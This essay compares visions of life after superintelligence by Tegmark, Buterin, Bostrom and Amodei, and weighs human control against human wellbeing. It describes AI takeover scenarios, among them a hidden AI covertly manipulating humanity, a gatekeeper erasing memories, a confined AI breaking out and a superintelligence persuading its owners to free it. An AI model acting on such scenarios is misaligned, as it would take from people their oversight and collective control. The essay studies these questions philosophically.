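# Human control and human wellbeing in visions of life after superintelligence: Tegmark, Buterin, Bostrom and Amodei

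## The four visions and the different things human control can mean

A superintelligence, in the usual sense, is an AI that exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, from proving theorems to running a company. Since 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei, who heads an AI company, have each published a well-known text on how people might live once such an AI exists. All four allow that people could be healthy, rich and safe. They differ over what people would still control, and over how much that matters if they are comfortable anyway.

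### The four texts

The earliest is a chapter by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The chapter, in his popular science book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), works through twelve "aftermath scenarios", which are lasting states of the world after humans have built superintelligence, prevented it or given up on it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short summary for the institute, introduces them as possibilities that depend on how AI comes about and develops. In one, an AI runs society by strict rules and most people approve. In another, humanity destroys itself before it has built any superintelligence. The scenarios are not forecasts. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that he really dislikes it when people ask what will happen,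 and his institute invited readers to say what future they would want.

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, in 2023 the second most valuable blockchain (a kind of shared database that runs without a central operator). Two events that autumn form the background to his political essay, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in favour of technology and the markets that build it. In November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to leave en masse. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but makes an exception for AI, and he treats the OpenAI affair as a warning against plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read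 the essay as a reply to the manifesto. Buterin rejects a future in which humans are the pets of machines. His own programme, d/acc, is to speed up defensive, decentralised and democratic technology. The d also stands for "differential", because he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, wrote about what might go wrong in his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) takes the opposite case, supposing that humans develop superintelligence safely and ethically and make good use of it. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and the world reaches what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. People can also redesign human nature. Bostrom sets aside illness, scarcity and danger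 so that he can focus on what the point of a human life would be in such a world.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. He had spoken mostly about AI's risks, and some people had come to think he was a pessimist. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace* to correct that impression. The essay describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right", because Amodei thinks fear is not enough of a motive and people need something to fight for. It covers health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. The "powerful AI" he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, which is close enough to superintelligence for a comparison. Amodei's company sells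 the technology he describes, and he says he had said so little about its benefits partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist. He also deliberately avoids uploaded minds and space travel, because he thinks a science-fiction tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a sequel in which he returned to the risks.

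### Different questions, and some false disagreements

Tegmark asks what could happen, Buterin what to refuse, Bostrom what would be worth living for, and Amodei what to aim for. Some of their apparent disagreements arise only because they are asking different questions. For example, Bostrom describes a world that doesn't need human effort in order to ask what life there could be like, not to urge anyone to hand the world over. A reader who shares all of Buterin's fears can ask the same question.

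Differences in time span mislead in a similar way. Amodei writes about the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, when slow experiments, legal limits and people's unwillingness to change their habits still limit what the machines can do. Tegmark's chapter is titled "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years". People could direct a great deal in the first decade and nothing a thousand years later, so descriptions of the two periods could differ without contradicting each other.

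Human control can also mean alignment, which is getting an AI to pursue what humans actually want. Buterin explains that an AI with any of a very wide range of goals will do better if it gathers resources and keeps itself safe. Because the Earth has lots of resources and humans are a predictable threat to the AI's safety, a superintelligence may have reason to get rid of them even if it bears them no ill will. Its makers could try to give it the goal of loving and protecting humans, but Buterin saw no known way to do this that would survive the AI's first unexpected situation. If alignment fails, humans may go extinct, which would make questions about the good life after superintelligence irrelevant.

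Bostrom and Amodei assume that alignment has succeeded. Buterin does not, but he also asks whether people would want to live in a world where humans survive. Solving alignment does not answer that question, because an AI could aim for exactly what is good for people and still decide everything on their behalf. The result would be a cared-for outcome, in which AI keeps humans safe and comfortable but humans lack collective control. There is a real dispute about this outcome, but it is hard to state because "human control" refers to several things that usually occur together today and might not in future.

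### Four kinds of control, and wellbeing

Collective control means that humans together can decide the course of their civilisation and can later change it. If a dictator had an obedient superintelligence, a human would be in charge, but humans together would have no say. Holding office is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a president whose army dictates which legislation he must approve. A parliament would be in much the same position if it passed whatever an AI drafted because no member could follow the reasoning. People can also have collective control and still live badly. For example, a voter in a failing state with honest elections may have helped her fellow citizens throw out three governments, yet the hospital has no medicine and she takes whatever work there is. She also does not feel that she directs anything, because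 her own ballot has never changed a result.

Personal autonomy means that a person can choose how to live her own life. This everyday phrase combines two things that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates. Freedom is the ability to act without constraint and, on some accounts, with the means to do so. Autonomy in a stricter sense concerns whether the desires that move a person are really her own. An AI could take away freedom by forbidding things, or autonomy by shaping people's wishes from childhood so that they never wanted anything it would otherwise have had to forbid.

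Philosophers disagree about whether such people would govern themselves. According to the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherentist, a person governs herself if her motives fit her own settled point of view, wherever that view came from. Other philosophers look at how she reasons, and hold that if indoctrination has left her unable to question her attitudes, her "programmers" govern her.

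A hobby gardener has a modest but undisputed form of personal autonomy, because she decides what to plant and when to give up on a crop. If she lives abroad and has no vote, she has no share in collective control. Her household doesn't need her to grow food, since it could buy everything from the supermarket. A summer of pests and back pain may make her miserable, but the choice to garden is still hers.

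Practical contribution means that some result that matters would be worse without what humans do. The gardener does not contribute in this sense, because supper would be just as good without her beans. A twelve-year-old who nurses her sick mother does, because the household would fall apart without her. She contributes even though she did not choose the task, is too young to vote, is exhausted, and does not feel in charge of her life. Bostrom's post-instrumental condition is, by definition, a world with very little practical contribution left, though its inhabitants might have every other good on this list.

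Felt control is people's belief that they direct their own lives, whether or not they do. A young man may be proud of having made his own way, even in jobs that bore him, when in fact his father arranged each one with a phone call. In Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario, as Conn summarises it, humanity is in a similar position. A nearly all-powerful AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. If surveyed, people would confidently but wrongly say that they ran their own affairs.

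Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which distinguishes it from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that a gift to charity may be morally good and may help others, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question. A well-treated prisoner seems to have wellbeing without any of the rest. He is warm and well fed, has friends and a library, and spends his mornings in a workshop making things that nobody uses. He cannot leave or vote, and he knows that other people control the prison.

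Some readers will object that a man in a cell cannot be living well, however content he is. Whether they are right depends on what wellbeing is.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of wellbeing. According to hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. According to objective list theories, it consists of several goods, such as knowledge or friendship, not just pleasure or fulfilled desire.

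For a hedonist, control matters only as a means to pleasure. If the prisoner enjoys his days as much as a free man does, he is as well off, and feeling in control is as good as being in control if it is equally pleasant. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard case against this view. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as the experience of writing a great novel, without her knowing she was plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Hedonists reply that the intuitions behind people's common reluctance to plug in are useful in ordinary life but may be poor evidence about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

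Desire theories make control part of a good life for anyone who wants it, but she must actually have control, not just the experience of it. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants if she only has the experience of writing one, and neither does someone who wants to run her own life but lives under a hidden protector. The case is less clear for someone who never wanted control. The encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from his earliest years. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he desires, yet his life might have gone better outside. Similarly, humans born into an outcome where they are cared for could fail to miss control because they had never known it, though their lives might have gone better with it. Some desire theorists respond by asking what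 a person would want if she were fully informed, which at least allows that the monk may have missed something.

Some objective lists, following the philosophers James Griffin and Connie Rosati, include autonomy, which they understand as living one's own life for oneself in an informed and reflective way. On such a list, the prisoner lacks something that is good for him even if he never misses it. These lists make personal autonomy part of wellbeing, but they don't obviously do the same for collective control, since a person might live her own life reflectively in a world whose course others had set.

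Welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value, is compatible with all three theories. A welfarist can care about control as a cause of wellbeing or as a part of it. Anyone who thinks that humanity should stay in charge even when this makes nobody's life better must reject welfarism.

### Five questions

These distinctions lead to five questions to ask about any vision of life after superintelligence. None is about whether the inhabitants believe they are in control, because people can believe that under almost any set of answers.

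1. Who decides the course of the world? It may be humans together, a few humans, one AI, or several AIs in competition.
2. Can people reverse that decision? They might vote, freely and by a large majority, to leave everything to an AI. The vote would be an act of collective control. The morning after, they would still have collective control only if they could take the decision back.
3. What can a person choose for herself? The answer has to cover where her wishes come from as well as what the rules allow.
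4. Does anything depend on what humans do? One test is to imagine that everybody stopped work tomorrow, and to ask whether any result that matters would be worse.
5. Are people well off, and according to which theory? A contented ward of a kind machine does very well by hedonism, and by a desire theory too if she wants nothing else. By a list that includes autonomy, her contentment does not settle the matter.

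## Tegmark's twelve scenarios and the humans who are looked after

Before Tegmark describes any of his scenarios in *Life 3.0*, he asks readers to write down what they want. Chapter 5 opens with seven questions, which in short form are:

1. Should there be superintelligence at all?
2. Should humans still exist, or should machines replace them? Or should humans become cyborgs (part machine) or uploads (minds that run as software)?
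3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should the aim be to maximise positive experiences, to minimise suffering, or to let this sort itself out?
6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should civilisation strive for a greater purpose that the reader sympathises with, or is it enough that future life forms seem content, even if their goals look banal?

Tegmark asks about control and good experiences in separate questions, so a reader can answer "machines" to the third and "maximise positive experiences" to the fifth without contradicting herself. Together, those answers describe a future in which machines are in control and humans are looked after. Tegmark suggests that readers revisit their answers after the chapter, in case the scenarios have changed their minds.

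The table below outlines all twelve scenarios. The second column follows Conn's one-line summaries, and the other two draw on Tegmark's longer descriptions.

| Scenario | What happens | Who sets the course | How people fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Competing superintelligences, though humans run their own zones | Many thrive, but nothing prevents squalor |
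| Benevolent dictator | One AI runs society by strict rules | The AI, openly | They live in luxury, and most approve |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and receive a guaranteed income | Humans, with no superintelligence | Very well, while it lasts |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise stays out of the way | Humans, on every matter but one | As well or as badly as they manage |
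| Protector god | A hidden AI nudges events to make people happy | The AI, secretly | Happily, with some avoidable suffering |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions | Whoever holds the AI | Anything from utopia to brutal repression |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | AI | They die out |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy children | AI | The last humans are happy, then die out |
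| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans around | The AI | They are alive but unhappy |
| 1984 | A worldwide surveillance state bans certain AI research | A bureaucracy that nobody can change | They go without the benefits of superintelligence, and dissenters keep quiet |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to premodern technology | Humans | They farm, fish and hunt, with no defence against natural disasters |
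| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself before it builds superintelligence | Nobody | They die out |

Tegmark also rates the scenarios separately on whether humans are in control, safe and happy, among other properties. The separate ratings are useful because humans in these scenarios often have control or happiness but not both. The dictator's subjects are mostly happy although they have no control, and most people could be wretched under an enslaved god even though humans are in control.

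Globaia's web page *How It Could Go* maps 34 possible AI futures by similar measures, with one axis for how much control humans keep and the other for how well they fare. Humans surrender control in most of these futures. The map only includes futures that people have thought of, so this majority doesn't make a loss of control more likely.

### What human control costs

Humans stay in charge, at least in name, in five of the twelve scenarios (the enslaved god, 1984, reversion, the egalitarian utopia and the gatekeeper), but each has a drawback.

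In the enslaved god scenario, humans confine a superintelligence, live off its inventions and remain masters of their own destiny, which seems to make it the most attractive of the twelve. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default. He quotes Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2015, as saying that machines are our slaves. But humans who fear a breakout can safely use only inventions they understand and can build themselves, so they get less from a confined AI than they would from a free one.

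Everyone who does not control the AI may face a greater harm. Its controllers could end disease and poverty, or they could live as gods and use other people as sex slaves and gladiators. Humans would be in control either way, but they would have collective control only if the controllers had to answer to humanity as a whole.

Even if the first controllers are good, Tegmark warns that their noble goals could turn into horrible ones under their successors within a few generations. Humanity would need a form of government that stayed sound for millennia. A single leader is efficient, but power corrupts. Outsiders, including the AI, might change the values of a leadership that is open enough to learn. Most organisations fall apart within years or decades. Tegmark's best example of one that has lasted is the Catholic Church, which critics accuse both of changing too little and of losing its way.

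If rival groups each held a superintelligence, the group that thought it was ahead would be tempted to strike first, and the weaker one would be tempted to relax control of its own AI to win. If the AI is conscious, keeping it locked up might amount to eternal solitary confinement. Tegmark considers building it without emotions, building it without consciousness, or letting it enjoy its own virtual world in its spare time. The virtual world would give it a reason to break out and get more computing power.

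In the 1984 scenario, named after George Orwell's novel, neither a machine nor any person rules. Tegmark compares everyone in it to pawns in a chess game whose rules nobody can change. The state has deleted the idea of superintelligence from its records, so most people do not know what it could have offered them. Those who want a more open society survive longer if they hide it. People in this scenario have no more collective control than the benevolent dictator's subjects, and they are much less comfortable.

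Reversion gives people a simple life without machines or secret police, but only after most of humanity is killed. In one sequel to the book's opening story, a team called the Omegas, which has built a superintelligent AI called Prometheus, takes over the world. An engineered pandemic then cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science. Robots raze the cities, remove the roads and power lines, and leave the survivors with early medieval tools. Finally, a thermonuclear explosion destroys Prometheus and the last robots. The survivors then run their own affairs, although they never chose this life and know nothing of the people who chose it for them. Tegmark thinks humanity would gain more than a thousand years free of worry about AI or totalitarianism, but he doubts it could stay low-tech forever without dying out.

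Tegmark takes the egalitarian utopia from *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain. Robots build anything people ask for from freely shared designs. A monthly income from the government covers any reasonable need and stops hoarders from taking too much. Since nobody has to earn a living, people invent and make art because they want to. Humans rather than machines still come up with new technology, so their inventions matter. Of the twelve scenarios, this one comes closest to combining collective control, practical contribution and comfort.

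This utopia may not last. The novel does not explain why nobody has built a superintelligence, and technical progress could produce one at any time. One candidate already in the story is Vertebrane, a network of brain implants that lets people share experiences and exercises their bodies while their minds are elsewhere. It can also switch off a person's control of her own muscles if she seems about to commit a crime, so personal autonomy has limits even here. Many people live almost entirely in Vertebrane's virtual worlds and seem uninterested in having children. Tegmark adds that the robots who do the work may be conscious, in which case the utopia depends on slaves.

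To make such a world last, humans would build a gatekeeper, a single superintelligence whose only goal was to prevent another one, with as little interference as possible. It might start by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers tried to build a superintelligence anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and if necessary sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their memories. It would not intervene for any other reason, even if humans caused each other terrible suffering or were about to drive themselves extinct.

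A gatekeeper leaves humans in collective control of nearly everything and does not look after them. But it permanently prevents them from building a superintelligence, even if all of them came to want one. Critics could say that this stunts humanity forever, and might trap it in the Solar System if settling the galaxy turns out to need a superintelligence's help. The interference is also greater than it sounds, because even the gatekeeper's mildest method is to influence what people believe, and some philosophers doubt whether a person influenced in this way governs herself at all.

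### Open rule by a kind machine

The benevolent dictator, at the other extreme, looks after everybody. It enforces rules it designed to make people happy. Its builders kept it from simply maximising the happiness people report, which it could do by putting everyone on a morphine drip. Instead, it uses a subtle definition of human flourishing that starts from the preferences evolution gave people. Poverty and disease are gone, machines produce everything, and most people find their lives fulfilling. Everybody also has a bracelet or implant through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or execute them.

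Because tastes differ, the AI has divided the Earth into sectors. In the knowledge sector people can learn as much as they are capable of, and if they like, the AI will lead them close to a beautiful idea and let them discover the rest. In the traditional sector they can grow their own food without fear of famine. There are also sectors for art, parties, wildlife, computer games, virtual worlds and different religions, and a prison sector. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add its own.

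People have a lot of choice within this system. Every child learns that she is free to move to another sector. Outside the prison sector, someone who breaks a local rule can either accept the punishment or leave the sector forever. Tegmark's example is two women who become lovers in a sector where homosexuality carries a prison sentence. They can go to jail, or leave and never see their old friends again unless those friends leave too.

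The women cannot get the law changed. People have personal autonomy only in that they can choose among the many options the AI provides, and they have no collective control. Some wish that humans had more say in shaping their society, but they keep quiet because they think it would be suicidal to challenge the AI. Some resent the limits on how many children they can have. Gun enthusiasts object to the weapons ban, and some scientists would like to build a superintelligence of their own. Many people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors and long to impose their own morals there. They too have lost a form of collective control, though the people in those other sectors are probably glad of that loss.

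The critics' silence makes it hard to know whether popular approval is sincere. Tegmark invented the dictatorship, so he can stipulate that most people think it is a good thing. In a real society of this kind, an opinion poll would prove little, because someone whose bracelet can kill her has a reason to give the approved answer.

The other main drawback Tegmark sees in life under the dictator is that it becomes pointless. More and more people move to the sectors where the AI gives them almost any experience they want. He compares them to a character in a Julian Barnes novel who spends ages in a heaven of food, golf and sex with celebrities, and eventually asks to be annihilated. People can still climb rocks or rediscover scientific laws, but they know it is only entertainment. The AI has already done the science, and people can just ask for anything that would improve their lives, so they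 have no practical contribution left to make.

Tegmark first says that most people find their lives highly fulfilling and meaningful, but later says that many find them pleasant but ultimately meaningless. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though the second group may be a large minority, or the satisfaction may wear off. If people end up miserable, the dictator has failed by its own standard, and one could object to it on grounds of wellbeing alone. To find out whether control matters for its own sake, one has to imagine a version of the scenario in which the satisfaction lasts.

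### A ruler in hiding

The protector god, the hidden AI that preserves people's feeling of control, tries to avoid this emptiness. Tegmark distinguishes it from the dictator using psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which places basic needs at the bottom. The dictator flawlessly provides food, shelter, safety and pleasure. The protector god also wants people to feel that their lives have meaning and purpose.

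It works through nudges too small for anyone to notice. Tegmark suggests that if one had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone would attribute to luck, and give people ideas for useful inventions in their sleep. A world like this could begin openly, with the Omegas handing control to Prometheus, which could later hide and erase people's knowledge that it exists.

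To stay hidden, the AI has to let some bad things happen. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know about German submarine attacks in advance but act on only some of them so that the enemy won't guess their secret. People also have only the technology they can understand and reinvent with a few hints, and the AI may hold back their progress to stay far enough ahead. A child could therefore die of a disease that the AI knows how to cure, while under the dictator the same child would live.

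The AI in this scenario mostly lets people make their own decisions, so a woman who chooses a career or a husband has usually made a real choice. SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book is therefore too sweeping when it calls this freedom illusory. Her work may matter as well. If the AI will not release a cure until a human discovers it, more people will die when a medical researcher gives up, although only because the AI has decided to hold back.

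The illusion is that humans are collectively in control. Voters and parliaments can decide what they like as long as the AI does not object too strongly. If it does, it changes the outcome through what looks like unexplained luck. People could not take back its power even by a unanimous vote, because they do not know it has any. In this respect they are worse off than the dictator's subjects, who know who rules them.

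### The zookeeper, and which humans are pets

The zookeeper AI gives people much less. Tegmark suggests that an all-powerful AI might keep a small breeding population of humans because they are entertaining and use almost none of its resources, the same reasons people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It would provide food, safety and just enough variety to keep them interesting to watch. People design zoos to make human visitors happy, not pandas, so Tegmark expects these humans' lives to be less fulfilling than they could be. They feel like zoo animals and sometimes lament their fate.

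Tegmark adds a second way such a zoo could arise. Designers tell a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, so it confines them to a happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes. These humans may have no complaints. Tegmark's summary at the end of the chapter lists the zookeeper as a friendly AI, which makes sense for the happiness factory but hardly for the version in which humans are kept like pandas in a zoo.

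Buterin's case against a future in which humans are pets relies on that comparison, so it helps to know which of Tegmark's scenarios it fits. A dog's owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies. A good owner also cares about the dog for its own sake, and the dog is usually content.

Humans in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario are as powerless as a pet dog but less well looked after, because the AI that keeps them has little interest in whether they are happy. Humans in the benevolent dictator scenario are more like the dog. The AI limits how many children they have, sets the rules and can punish them, all for their benefit, and most of them approve. Tegmark describes their Earth as a "highly enriched zoo environment".

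The comparison is still imperfect. Dogs do not choose their household from a list or discuss whether they should run it. The comparison fits the dictator's subjects better than people under the protector god, who are more like deer in a nature reserve that never see the warden. Tegmark does compare humans to a pet in the descendants scenario, where AIs offer every human an adorable robotic child. He says a family with a robot baby and a human baby might come to resemble a present-day family with a human baby and a puppy. The baby and the puppy are equally cute at first, but the puppy is less intelligent and ends up on a leash, and the human child would be in the puppy's position beside the robot.

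The zookeeper scenario is a poor test of the pets argument, because almost anyone would turn down a life in which people are unhappy, including someone who thinks control has no value of its own. The dictator scenario is the harder case, because rejecting it means rejecting health, safety and luxury for people who mostly like the arrangement.

### What readers chose, and why Tegmark did not rank

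Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, published the first 14,866 responses to a questionnaire that accompanied his book. The questionnaire asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, what a future civilisation should strive for, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The SuperSummary guide to the book reports that the egalitarian utopia was the favourite, but gives no figures.

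A preference for the egalitarian utopia could reflect a wish for human control, since humans are in charge there and no superintelligence exists, but people may equally have liked the free goods or the income for life. The sample is also an unreliable guide to public opinion, because anyone could take part and those who did were probably more interested in AI than most people. The survey page referred them to Conn's one-line summaries of the options. The summary of the egalitarian utopia mentions peaceful coexistence and a guaranteed income but omits the main problem in Tegmark's chapter, which is that such a society may end up building a superintelligence anyway.

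Tegmark found that his friends and colleagues did not agree on a favourite scenario, and that people who liked a scenario also tended to be bothered by something in it.

Tegmark arguably should have ranked the scenarios himself. He lists a plan that kills most of humanity alongside a world with free houses, then asks readers which they like. As a physicist, he has no special authority on such matters, but he had thought about them for longer than most of his readers had.

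Tegmark is less neutral than the complaint suggests. He writes that a universe without any conscious beings would arguably be the worst scenario imaginable. He also argues that the conquerors and descendants scenarios are remarkably similar over billions of years, because they differ only in how the last humans feel and what they believe will happen afterwards. There is also a good reason not to rank all the scenarios. To place the dictator above or below the egalitarian utopia, he would have had to decide how much happiness a given amount of control is worth, and his readers disagree about that.

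A ranking by preference would also not show which worlds can last. Tegmark doubts that several superintelligences would keep the peace, or respect human property, for thousands of years, and he thinks a confined AI might well break out. The egalitarian utopia may last only a few decades.

These doubts remove most of the options for a reader who cares most about collective control. Among the scenarios with a superintelligence, humans remain in charge only if they can confine it or limit it to the gatekeeper's task. A reader who trusts neither arrangement has a reason to want no superintelligence at all.

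### From a list of options to a ban

Tegmark later opposed building superintelligence, but in 2017 he presented himself as a host for the discussion. Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, records an interview in which he said that he did not tell people whether to worry or what to think, but wanted them to talk about futures they would like. He said it would be a terrible strategy for a student seeking career advice to say only that in twenty years she might have cancer or have been run over by a tractor.

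In the same interview he raised the problem of people who have everything they need and nothing to do. Some medieval princes had all the money they wanted, he said, and destroyed themselves with opium. He was still hopeful, because children seem perfectly happy without jobs. Children do show that people can be happy without work, but adults make most of their important decisions for them, and children expect to grow up.

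In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark disagreed with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thought it premature to research how to control a superintelligence when nobody knew what form it would take. Tegmark replied that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no reason to avoid thinking about it.

In October 2025 his Future of Life Institute went much further and backed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which it announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. According to the announcement, leading experts believe that superintelligence is less than ten years away and warn that nobody knows how to control it. The signatories want companies to develop controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy, education and other fields. Of the twelve scenarios, this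 vision is closest to the egalitarian utopia, but without the abolition of property.

Tegmark said in the announcement that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure appears to come from a poll that the Future of Life Institute published in the same month, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. Only 5% thought that developers should build advanced AI as quickly as possible. The other 95% include people who would accept slower or more tightly regulated development.

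The poll's other results are more informative. Of those surveyed, 64% wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until someone had proved that it was safe and that people could control it, or never to build it. Strong regulation was supported by 73% and opposed by 12%. The institute campaigns for such regulation and gave respondents short descriptions of the key terms before asking for their views, so it is useful to compare its results with another survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) also reports widespread support for slowing down and regulating advanced AI, based on a nationally representative US survey run from 2021 to 2023.

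It is less clear what these people would think of a kind and competent AI ruler. Taken literally, a demand that AI be "controllable" excludes the benevolent dictator, but someone may make that demand because she is afraid of being killed. The reasons people gave against advanced AI are similarly mixed. The most popular were human extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Fear of extinction is about survival, but enfeeblement, in which humans become weak or helpless because machines do everything for them, could happen even if the AI treated everyone well.

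Tegmark has also become more specific about which humans should be in control. In a February 2026 statement from the Future of Life Institute, he said that people's safety and basic rights must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy, and called on lawmakers to set legal limits.

Tegmark's own book contains a serious objection to a ban. In 2017 he thought that only a global totalitarian state could make humanity give up technology on a broad scale. If only some countries gave up a transformative technology, the rest would gradually become rich and powerful enough to take over. His example is the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, but they had not developed firearms as aggressively as the Europeans, and they stood no chance against the British. This reasoning leads him to the 1984 scenario, where the state bans only certain kinds of AI research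 but still has to watch everyone.

Supporters of the ban can reply that a country could control its firearms but may not be able to control a superintelligence. If nobody can, a country that builds one in secret will lose power along with everyone else. It would then have no reason to cheat, and the ban would need much less surveillance. This reply depends on every capable government and company believing that control is impossible, because any that think they could confine a superintelligence would still be tempted to build one.

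## Buterin's case against a future in which humans are pets

Like Tegmark in 2017, Buterin doubts that a permanent ban would work. He argues in *My techno-optimism* that someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group that experiments with a few graphics chips. Even if humans survive, he expects them to end up as pets, which he does not want however well the machines treat them.

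Buterin makes the case informally, but it has five steps:

1. In the fictional future that people like best, AIs run everything and humans are their pawns.
2. Humans could not stay in command of machines far more intelligent than they are.
3. Having many competing AIs instead of one would not leave humans in control.
4. Humans are therefore likely to become pets, and would find it very hard to stop being pets.
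5. Life as a pet is bad, even if it is comfortable.

The first four steps are about what would happen. Only the last is a value judgement, and Buterin says the least about it.

### Life in the Culture

Buterin asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The science fiction magazine Strange Horizons (2014) calls it one of the genre's best-loved utopias. Banks wrote about it from 1987 until shortly before his death in 2013. Amodei also draws on one of the Culture novels.

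The Culture consists of slightly enhanced humans and superintelligent AIs called Minds. The humans are healthy and comfortable and have plenty to entertain them. They could live indefinitely, but most choose to die after about 400 years, apparently because they are bored.

Buterin objects that the Minds are completely in charge. When humans do something important in the novels, they do it on a Mind's behalf. He quotes *Against the Culture*, an essay in which Gavin Leech points out that even the characters who look like heroes are an AI's agents. One of the few exceptions is a man called Zakalwe, who can do immoral things that the Minds don't want to do. Buterin finds even these roles contrived. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds don't do everything themselves, and thought its answers were weak.

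Leech's complaint is mainly about practical contribution. A machine could do almost anything better than a human in the Culture, so human projects risk being inauthentic. But he lists ways people can respond. A climber can order a Mind not to catch her if she falls, and delete any backup of her mind so that the danger is real. People can also leave for an old-fashioned and less free civilisation, or join Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, to spread freedom among them. Leech doubts that many would bother, because he thinks few people need to be needed badly enough to give up the Culture's comforts.

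A dog has none of these options. It cannot refuse rescue or move to another household because life in its own is too easy. The Culture also interferes less than Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which fits everybody with a device that can punish or kill them. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) says that only someone who commits a serious enough crime gets a "slap drone", a semi-intelligent machine that supervises offenders with or without their consent. So if a pet is a creature whose owner decides how it lives, the Culture's citizens are not pets.

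It is harder to tell whether the Culture's humans have collective control. In his 1994 essay "A Few Notes on the Culture", Banks writes that anyone can call a vote on any issue and that every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Under these rules, Buterin is wrong that the Minds are completely in charge. But humans would have to vote on matters that the Minds understand far better, using information that mostly comes from the Minds, and then rely on the Minds to carry out the result. The real test of human control would be whether the Minds carried out a decision that the humans had won by vote but the Minds thought foolish.

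The right to leave the Culture does not settle the question either. An emigrant gains control of her own life, but her leaving does not change the Culture. She also needs somewhere to go. The galaxy in the novels is full of other civilisations, but people on an Earth run by one AI might have no alternative.

Novels are weak evidence about what real machines would do. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, suspects in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many idyllic pictures of future cities violate basic principles of psychology or economics, even if they are plausible as stories. But Buterin needs only the modest point that Banks, who was writing a utopia and could give his human characters any job he liked, still had trouble finding them something important to do.

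### Why humans would not stay in command

In *Star Trek*, ordinary humans give the orders and highly capable computers obey. Buterin can imagine this only as a temporary stage, about a decade before computers fly the starships without a crew and the ships no longer need large hallways, artificial gravity or climate control.

Buterin gives two reasons, competition and persuasion. A human commander would be far less intelligent than the machine and would have less information, so civilisations that let AI decide would outperform those in which humans insisted on deciding. On persuasion, he asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and whether, if they could talk to the child for long enough, they could get the child to sign a paper setting them free. He has not run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is a strong yes.

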